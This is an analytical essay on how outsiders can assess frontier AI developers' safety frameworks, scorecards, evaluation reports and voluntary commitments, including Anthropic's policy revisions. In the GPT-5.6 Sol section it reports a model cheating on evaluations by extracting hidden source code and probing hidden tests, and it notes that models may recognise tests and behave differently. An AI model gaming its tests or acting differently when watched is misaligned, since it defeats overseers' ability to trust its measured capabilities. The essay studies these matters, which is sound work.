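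Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli provide part of the missing comparison in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They studied more than 70 large American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), including some that did well in the financial crisis and some that did badly. They built an index of the strength and independence of each company's risk function. It covered whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best-paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had relevant experience.

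Comparing a risk officer's pay with the chief executive's is meant to measure the officer's standing. If the chief executive earns $10 million, a risk officer on $4 million probably has more influence than one on $400,000, even if both have the same title and written duties.

Companies that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and share returns, and lower tail risk during it. Tail risk measures how badly a company's shares do on their worst days, for example by averaging the losses on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, about 13 days. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a stronger risk function in one year also went with lower tail risk and higher profitability the next.

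This supports the inquiries' emphasis on the standing of risk staff, using a sample that includes banks that survived. It does not fully establish cause, because no regulator has assigned powerful risk officers to banks at random. A cautious board may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans. If so, weakening the officer alone might change little. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to reduce this problem, and their use of the previous year's index makes it less likely that good results caused the strong risk function.

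The index also uses disclosed features of a bank, such as pay and committee meetings, which Krawiec would expect a firm with a cosmetic system to imitate. These were still informative in these years, perhaps because few outsiders were scoring banks on them. A bank that expected a reward for a high score could pay a docile risk officer a large salary, which would also give the officer a reason not to object.

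## Document studies of frontier developers' safety frameworks

Several groups now score frontier AI developers, much as Ellul and Yerramilli scored banks' risk management functions. But these groups work mainly from published safety frameworks, and they have no later losses to check their scores against. They can establish what a company has promised and how easily an outsider could tell if it broke the promise.

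### Sixty-five criteria for twelve companies

Around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies committed to publishing safety frameworks. Twelve had done so by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. The twelve include the five companies whose models the researchers considered the most capable (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic), as well as Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42. The study does not grade the six companies that made the same commitment but had not published a framework.

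The researchers adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The four groups of criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, for instance as a number of deaths or a described scenario. A framework scores 0 percent if it never mentions a criterion's subject, 25 if it addresses it partially and 75 if it gives substantial detail, with tentative wording such as "we may consider" scoring lower than a firm "we will".

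Each of the four groups counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent in them and had the highest overall score, 34 percent. OpenAI came second with 33 percent, and Cohere had the lowest score, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

These scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, taken from industries with decades of practice. An earlier rapid review by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which used a different standard, gave Amazon 58 percent, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave it 18 percent. It is more useful to compare the frameworks with what the industry has already written. A company that copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion from its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median.

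The gap between the typical and best scores is widest in governance, where they are 20 and 75 percent. Companies could borrow risk officers, board committees and internal audit from banking, yet eight of the twelve scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. In risk analysis, by contrast, even the best provisions combined would reach only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods to write down.

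None of the twelve companies scored above 10 percent for committing to look for kinds of danger not already on its list, and all scored below 25 percent for stating how much risk they would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 percent. All twelve scored zero for promising that outside evaluators could report their findings without interference.

One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two others then reviewed all 780 scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This process should catch careless mistakes and inconsistent treatment of different companies, but it does not measure how often two people working separately would give the same score. Choosing between "partially" addressed (25 percent) and "moderately" addressed (50 percent) is a matter of judgement. The team published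 the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 percent. The researchers disclose this. The score need not reflect favouritism, since people who know what graders look for will probably help to write a document that contains it.

### Why another scorecard ranks the companies differently

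The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to June 2026 on 37 indicators, ranging from benchmark results to whistleblowing policies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every area. No company's overall grade was higher than a C+. Readers can compare the institute's grades for safety frameworks with SaferAI's scores.

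| Company | Overall score from Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 percent | B- |
| OpenAI | 33 percent | C+ |
| Meta | 21 percent | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20 percent | C |
| xAI | 16 percent | D |

The two scorecards agree except on Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues had noticed the same disagreement with an earlier edition of the index. They attributed it to the index's wider scope, since the index also gave credit for work such as safety research, while their own study counted only explicit commitments. In their study, Meta gained points for describing how its models might be used to cause a catastrophe, and Google DeepMind lost points for phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

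Wider scope can explain the gap in the overall grades, where Meta is well behind. It is a less convincing explanation for the grades in the table, because the institute's experts were also judging frameworks there and used SaferAI's own indicators. But the experts could weigh the indicators as they liked. They criticised Meta for its treatment of chemical and biological risks, which they considered severe, and credited Google DeepMind for tying its security measures to levels developed by RAND. Several companies had also updated their frameworks by then.

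The disagreement is small. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising two or three of Google DeepMind's scores from 25 to 50 percent would bring it level with Meta.

The agreement on the other companies is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's evidence as well as its indicators. Two teams working independently might have differed more. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

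Changes in rank over time are just as hard to interpret. According to the news site Semafor, Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in SaferAI's October 2024 ratings, and Meta had overtaken it by the next round. Meta had published a new framework in February 2025, which may explain its rise. But SaferAI had also stopped considering system cards and published research, which it had included in the 2024 ratings, so a company's rank could have changed even if its practices had not.

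### Wording that leaves room for a gap

The scorecards are most useful for their details, because they show which sentences an outsider could hold a company to. The table gives examples of wording that makes this difficult, taken from the 2025 versions of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded.

| Feature of the wording | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold without measurable terms | xAI "may" shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" | How large a risk has to be, and whether xAI must act even then |
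| A safeguard described by its aim | Meta will bring risk down to "moderate levels" | Which test result would show that it had succeeded |
| No named decision-maker | Google DeepMind refers to an "appropriate governance function" | Who can refuse a release |
| A duty that depends on competitors | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival goes ahead without equivalent ones | How far protection could fall while Anthropic still complied |

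Many companies set their thresholds at the point where a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone attempting serious harm. If novices in a trial completed 40 percent of a laboratory task with a model's help and 30 percent with a search engine, the developer could decide after seeing the result whether a ten-point difference was meaningful, and no outsider could show that it had broken its policy.

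OpenAI's framework contains a much more precise threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company would cross it by making a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. People could still argue about what counts as a generation, but someone with access to the company's records could check the dates. The South Korean company Naver made a simpler commitment, to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

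Companies described safeguards against misuse more vaguely than thresholds. None came close to stating a measurable standard for these safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Companies were often more exact about security against theft, probably because they could draw on established cybersecurity practice. Amazon, for example, named the encryption standards it uses. If a developer describes a safeguard only by its aim, staff can operate it faithfully for years without learning whether it works, so means-ends decoupling can persist even when they are sincere.

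Google DeepMind's previous framework named three internal councils, which the September 2025 version replaced with the general phrase in the table. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI names a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it. A named group can be as weak as the risk function at HBOS, but when a framework names nobody, an investigator may not even know whom to ask.

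There is a serious argument for clauses about competitors. If a dangerous ability is already widely available, one more company holding back protects few people and hurts that company a lot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. Anthropic promised, in the same passage as its clause, to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation.

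If each company measures its safeguards against the others', safeguards could weaken across the industry. Suppose one developer's safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 95 percent. The first developer relaxes its safeguards to match, the rival then drops to 90 percent, and the first follows. Both may have complied with their own frameworks throughout, so a reviewer looking for gaps between policy and practice would find none.

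California's law and the scorecards also create opposing incentives, because a large developer that writes "will" instead of "may" gets a better score but risks a penalty. Stelling and colleagues reply that this risk is the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. They are right about what frameworks are for, but a company's lawyers have little reason to pursue that goal.

### When a developer rewrites its promises

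Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was grading them, which let the researchers compare versions. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside specialists test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give vetted specialists unredacted versions of what it publishes. It also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately into something it "may" do. Google DeepMind had described one research threshold as an acceleration to, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate. It changed this to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", and added a provision for weighing its risks against those of competitors.

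Stelling and colleagues point out that such changes may reflect learning, or may affect only the public document while internal practice stays the same or improves. The companies did not explain the changes clearly enough for outsiders to tell.

Anthropic's revision was larger, and the company explained it at length. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the original framework of September 2023 as a set of capability levels, each with the safeguards required to keep risk acceptable, backed by a commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic would instead consider a pause depending on what competitors were doing.

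The new policy also added sections on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and on Risk Reports, with rules for how external reviewers are chosen, what access they get and what their reviews contain. It now separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years, and that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Stelling and colleagues report another argument for flexibility, which is that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. A developer that must stop work when it finds a dangerous capability has a reason not to find one, much as the German banks had a reason to report low risk. A developer whose only duty is to publish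 an honest judgement may well be more honest about the risk.

But an honest judgement, like an accurate audit in Gujarat, changes little unless someone acts on it. Under Anthropic's new policy, a worrying Risk Report may lead to public criticism or a decision by the company's leaders, but it no longer triggers a unilateral pause.

Critics read the change as a retreat. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that it "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took the findings to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The institute's experts still gave Anthropic's framework the best grade because it was the most detailed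 and provided for outside review, even though the company had withdrawn its most demanding promise.

Anthropic publicly withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally, which is different from decoupling, where a company keeps a policy on paper but doesn't follow it. Legislators and customers now know not to rely on such a pause, and anyone who objects can say so. If Anthropic's managers would never have paused alone, the old commitment was already empty and the new policy describes the company more accurately, but if they would have, the public has lost some protection. Comparing the two versions of the policy can't show which is true.

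Revising a framework can hide decoupling if the developer's conduct has already departed from it. For example, a developer might promise outside testing before every release, skip it in May and delete the promise in June. A reviewer who compared the company's conduct with its current framework in September would find no breach. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. Because they were only in a draft, this doesn't prove that xAI broke a commitment, and it may have had other reasons to remove them. But someone who read only the final version would not know to ask why they were removed.

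Reviewers need to judge each release by the framework in force on that day. Anthropic makes this easier by including a changelog, but its policy has been changing quickly. It published four versions between September 2023 and May 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) came out in April, after version 3.0, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was out by July. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes within months, but it gives outsiders more versions to compare.

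Companies can also move promises between documents. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and in December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive, which is sensible for a study of what the company has promised. But a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may be harder to enforce than one in the document a company designates as its framework under SB 53.

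### A good score for a well-written document

SaferAI's criteria cover whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is any good. A company can score well for defining a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit even if it then hires an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise. A careful company may score badly because its framework gives little detail. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and say that outsiders cannot distinguish between them without independent auditing. The Future of Life Institute likewise has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

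A company could score 54 percent by adopting its peers' best provisions. SaferAI published the relevant quotations and a suggested improvement for every criterion, so a competent lawyer could probably assemble such a framework in a few weeks without any engineer changing a test. The guidance is as useful to an imitator as to a company that wants to improve. The researchers call closing the gap a substantial gain in safety, but they assume that better frameworks go with lower risk. Nobody has tested this assumption for AI, and the plants certified under ISO 14001 give some reason to doubt it.

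The scores may reflect the same problem. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the leading five. Those companies may have better ideas about risk management, but the researchers suggest they may also find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

A low score on a particular criterion is often more informative than a high total. If a framework names no decision-maker, the public has no commitment on that point to check, however good the company's internal arrangements are. A high score gives a reviewer something to compare with the company's conduct, but few companies had arranged for anyone to make that comparison. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and only G42 and Anthropic firmly committed to regular outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks. In the version of its framework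 that SaferAI graded, Anthropic limited these roughly annual reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which left means-ends decoupling outside their scope.

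## Evaluation reports: whether the tests support the conclusions

A review limited to procedural compliance would not cover whether a developer's test results justify its decision about a model. An evaluation report's conclusion can be unsupported even if every number in the report is correct.

### From a threat to a release decision

One fear is that a model will help someone with little training make a known pathogen. The table shows how a developer reasons from that fear to a decision to release the model.

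| Link | In this example | How it can be cosmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A novice makes a known pathogen with the model's help | The description is so broad that no test could address it |
| Threshold | The model gives novices substantial help in the laboratory | The developer sets or rewords the threshold after seeing the result |
| Test | Questions about why a laboratory procedure failed | The questions are too easy, or unrelated to the hard part of the work |
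| Result | The model answers 60 percent correctly | Testers made little effort, or tested a different version of the model |
| Judgement | 60 percent is too low to help a novice much | Nobody compared the score with people's, or the reasons are unpublished |
| Safeguard | Filters block dangerous questions | The developer tries only crude ways of getting round the filters |
| Release decision | The company releases the model with the filters | Managers would have released it whatever the tests found |

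If a test is so easy that every recent model scores above 90 percent, the developer can dismiss another high score because earlier models did as well and caused no catastrophe. Researchers call such a test saturated. A very hard test can also mislead, because a model may fail it and still be capable enough to be dangerous.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for example by giving it tools, better instructions or repeated attempts. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten, a report based on single attempts will give a score of 10 percent. But someone who can make twenty independent attempts and recognise a correct answer will succeed at least once about 88 percent of the time.

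Weak elicitation also makes a reassuring result less informative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that 95 percent of harmless models test negative for it. If thorough testers can elicit the ability in nine out of ten dangerous models, a negative result lowers the reader's estimate to about 3 percent. If hurried testers can elicit it in only half of them, the same published result lowers the estimate to only about 12 percent.

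A score of 60 percent may sound modest if the report doesn't mention that specialists average 45. Results also depend on which version of the model was tested. A model with safety training may refuse to answer and so look less capable than it is, which is a good reason to test a version without that training. A version from halfway through development may be weaker than the one customers get.

### Attempts to grade the reports

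In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, compared the reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the conclusions the companies drew from them. Models often scored well on the tests of dangerous capabilities, and his main complaint was that the companies usually did not explain why the results indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, but OpenAI placed it just below the company's High threshold without saying what result would have put it above.

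This was one reader's judgement of models that the companies have since replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI now treat their best models as having crossed the lower of their two main biological thresholds. That answers part of his objection, but the same question now applies to the higher threshold.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A developer that follows it explains how each test relates to a threat, how testers elicited the model's ability, how well people did on the same test, and what results would have changed its conclusion. The last item is particularly useful, because a developer that has named a disqualifying score in advance will find it awkward to explain that score away. The standard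 covers disclosure, so a developer could comply by fully describing an irrelevant test, but a specialist could then see that it was irrelevant.

Some of the most regular scrutiny in 2026 has come from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). In *GPT 5.5*, he found OpenAI's card for that model thin and "more pro forma" than Anthropic's recent ones. He was not confident that its tests would catch a new dangerous capability, though he thought the model unlikely to pose major new risks. Anthropic's cards are longer but do not always rest on better tests. In *Claude Opus 5*, he pointed out that the company's tests of whether a model could act autonomously were fully saturated, so its conclusion depended on general impressions. These are one commentator's opinions and he uses no scoring scheme, but they concern current models.

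### Claude Opus 5.5, link by link

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out with the model on 22 September. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. It treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The CB-1 finding needs little proof, because a mistake would mean only that Anthropic had protected a harmless model too heavily. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the two as one model with different levels of protection. Fable, the version for general use, has safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology. These safeguards probably inconvenience some legitimate scientists, so the finding has a drawback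 for Anthropic.

The CB-2 finding needs a stronger argument, starting with the threshold. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the threshold's wording, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of company policies. The old wording described a model that assists moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires that the model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that made an expert team three times faster without being able to replace its best scientist could arguably meet the old description but not the new one.

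In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These statements are easier to reconcile under the new wording than under the old. ConductAtlas took the new wording from the card for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, so Anthropic did not change the threshold after publishing its finding on Mythos 5. Only internal records could show whether early test results had influenced the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy since the previous Risk Report.

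Anthropic then judged Opus 5.5 by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Across its tests, it found that the two models differed only modestly, and that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. It concluded that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human expertise.

Comparing a new model with a similar one that the company has already studied is reasonable and saves time, but the new conclusion is then only as strong as the earlier one, and small improvements can accumulate. If six successive models each scored 4 percent higher than the last, every step would look modest, but the sixth would score about 27 percent higher than the original model. Comparing each model with the same fixed reference model would show the total gain. "Several" is also vague. Opus 5.5 may have improved on other disqualifying weaknesses,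 in which case a reader needs to know whether the remaining ones are enough to keep it below CB-2.

The kind of weakness also matters. According to thezvi, Anthropic attributed the biology limitations of Opus 5, an earlier model, partly to the model's habit of over-engineering and misjudging the scope of a task. A knowledgeable team might correct that habit with firmer instructions. The team would have more trouble compensating for poor scientific judgement, since that is the expertise it would want from the model.

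Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names Frontier Design and METR among the outside organisations that tested the model before release. METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do, examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model (METR, 2026). METR had access for ten business days, used five tasks and did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary, and METR approved the final text. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic cites external testing in support of its finding on AI research, but not its finding on chemical and biological weapons.

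| Link | What a reader can check | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Whether the card uses the wording of the policy in force | That Anthropic did not choose the wording with results in mind |
| Test and result | Whether published scores for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 are close | That testers drew out the full ability of both models |
| Judgement | Whether the stated reasons fit the CB-2 definition | That the remaining weaknesses would really hold back a weapons team |
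| Safeguard | How the public version responds when researchers try to bypass its protections | How well Anthropic controls its own staff's use of the model |
| Release decision | The date and the safeguards Anthropic announced | Whether anyone argued against release, and what happened to the objection |

The right-hand column does not show that Anthropic did anything wrong, because a company with an excellent testing team would ask its readers for the same trust.

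### GPT-6 Astra

For some links, OpenAI sets out its reasoning more explicitly, which lets critics dispute it. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices struggle mainly with practical laboratory skills, especially the unwritten knowledge needed to work out why an experiment has failed. It therefore runs four tests of those skills and also considers other evidence, such as attempts by outside experts to get harmful help from the model.

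Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of the four tests. Two of those three may be saturated, and OpenAI is considering retiring them. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High, but says that laboratory studies with human participants could change that conclusion.

The scores are hard to interpret because Astra refuses to answer some questions and OpenAI counts those refusals as successes. Under this rule, a model that answered 45 of 100 questions correctly, got 25 wrong and refused 30 would score 75 percent. It would score 64 percent if refusals were left out, and 45 percent if they counted as failures. OpenAI's rule is cautious, since a model may know the answer to a question it refuses. But Astra refused more often than earlier models on some tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to this rather than to greater ability.

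OpenAI calls the scores adjusted for refusals a conservative upper bound. It also says that its evaluations in general give a lower bound, because better prompting, more computing time or further training might reveal more ability. Both statements are reasonable, but a score that may be too high for one reason and too low for another does not establish a maximum or a minimum for the model's true ability.

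The higher threshold, Critical, covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI had used three biological design tests for this threshold. It is replacing two of them with three new ones, and Astra did not exceed the Critical level on any of the resulting four. Replacing weak tests is good practice, and OpenAI published the results of the retired tests one last time so that readers can compare them with earlier models' results. But readers cannot easily verify that OpenAI set the Critical levels for the new tests before it saw Astra's scores.

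OpenAI also found that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. In response, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter safeguards. It also initially limited access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers, as it had announced shortly before the release. Declaring a model dangerous can also attract publicity and customers, but in this case readers can at least trace the finding to a restriction on the product.

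### One model, three results

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed how much a result can depend on a single scoring rule. METR gives a model software tasks of many different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

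| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The way testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. A model that succeeds honestly on one of six long tasks, fails one and cheats on four has a success rate of 17 percent if cheating counts as failure and 83 percent if it counts as success. If the testers discard the cheating attempts, the rate is 50 percent, but it is based on only two tasks. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

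There are arguments for each rule. A model that cheated may have been unable to do the task honestly, which supports counting the attempt as a failure. But it may instead have taken a shortcut on a task it could do, and finding a hidden answer is itself a skill that matters for some dangers. If a framework had set a threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, the model would have been below it under METR's standard method and above it under either alternative. A developer could have published only the 11.3-hour result and truthfully said that METR had followed its usual procedure.

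METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the general trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be sound, but the test designed to measure the ability did not establish it.

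OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight. METR also observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. If models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, even an honest report may be wrong.

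### Secrecy, speed and immature science

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything, but these apply mainly to the contents of a test. Detailed test questions about weapons could help an attacker, and future models might learn the answers from the published report. A company could usually publish other details without teaching anyone to make a weapon, such as how many experts judged the results, when it chose the pass mark, how many attempts the model had and how well people performed.

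An outside reviewer can read the parts of a report that are withheld from the public. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February, then wrote a second review of a revised version it received on 3 March. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, but they no longer depend entirely on the company's account of what it withheld.

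Speed is harder to accommodate. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1, which helps to explain why Anthropic judged it by comparison with the earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on evaluation integrity under time pressure, so the company recognises the problem. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had set up the original tests wrongly. It had also clarified which alignment tests it had constructed after training the model. Publishing such corrections is a sign of good faith, but by then most customers will have decided whether to use the model. Competition may explain the hurry, but a developer can still delay the release or limit access until it has finished its tests.

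The most persuasive reply is that the science is immature. Nobody has established how a model's score on a virology test relates to the chance that a novice using it would succeed in a laboratory. Trials in which novices attempt the laboratory work, some with a model's help, are closer to the threat than written questions are, but they take time, and a developer may have released a better model before the results arrive. So every developer has to rely partly on judgement.

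Developers can point to the immature science of evaluation to justify an uncertain conclusion, but not a confident one. Anthropic said that its June finding was less clear than earlier ones, which readers could not have learned from a bare "threshold not reached." Even with existing science, a developer can also name the evidence that would change its mind.

### What a safety case would add

A safety case can make the reasoning visible. It is a structured argument that regulators already require from refineries and chemical plants. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has drafted examples for AI.

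Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that these examples lack important parts of the original method. Their main objection is that most proposals for AI start the safety case after the developer has trained the model, and argue that the model is safe to release because testers have found no serious problem. Engineers in other fields build a safety case from the start of a design until the system goes out of service, and use it to change the design. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and testing it against bird strikes is one step in a much longer argument for its safety.

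For an AI model, earlier decisions could include leaving dangerous biological material out of the training data, or rejecting a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Later decisions could include monitoring how people use the model and deciding which discoveries would lead the company to withdraw it.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise a draft argument about cyberattacks for attaching evidence directly to a claim without explaining how the evidence supports it. The same gap can appear in a system card. Suppose the claim is that a model cannot replace a leading weapons scientist, and the evidence is that it gave poor strategic advice in tests. The developer still has to argue that good strategic advice is essential to the work, that a team could not get it elsewhere, and that better prompting or many more attempts would not improve the model's advice. Writing these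 steps down lets outsiders examine more than the score, and a biologist can then challenge the weakest step.

A safety case can itself be cosmetic, as the Nimrod's was. The safety engineering literature calls this paper safety. Haddon-Cave proposed writing "risk cases" instead, but according to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later reviewed the idea and rejected it. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

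Greenblatt's worry seems justified for a document that a company starts in the week before release, when nobody wants to find a flaw. It applies less to one started before training. Whenever the company starts, a safety case also needs an agreed level of acceptable risk, which neither California's law nor most developers have set.

Anthropic has adopted some of the structure. Its August Risk Report divides the argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, including that such models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat analysis is sufficient. Its section on limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Numbered claims make it easier to find the step that fails, but they are also easy to imitate. Dated drafts would be harder to fake, particularly if they showed that the company had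 changed how it trained the model because a claim was unsupported.

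## Developers' promises checked against their conduct

A developer can argue well for a model's safety and still skip a step it promised to take. To detect this, an outsider has to compare each promise with what the company did, but most of the evidence is on the company's own computers.

### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, they promised to search their own models for dangerous behaviour, to report what the models can and cannot do, and to protect the models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

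Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators in the White House's own words. They used only what each company had published to judge whether it had satisfied each indicator by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

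The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI led with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. Security of the weights was the weakest commitment. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on it, and the average was 17 percent. (Elsewhere in the paper the average is 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits the companies' individual scores.)

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company with good security also has a reason not to publish details that could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that at least one company had published enough to earn the point on each security indicator.

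Full marks can also say little about a company's conduct. Fourteen companies got them for labelling AI-generated sound and images, though many companies in the study make no models that produce either. Meta earned the child-protection point by partnering with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The indicator that came closest to testing the internal risk function was whether a company empowered its trust and safety team. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, and OpenAI, which scored highest overall, did not.

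The study therefore measures how much evidence of activity companies publish. It cannot show whether they acted because of the commitments, since a company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same score as one that started because it promised to. The researchers suggest that companies report what they did about a promise, perhaps six months after making it.

### Checks on single releases

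A release gives outsiders firmer evidence to check, because the promise, the test results and the launch all have dates. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, runs a tracker called Watchtower that records changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of the tracker's cases.

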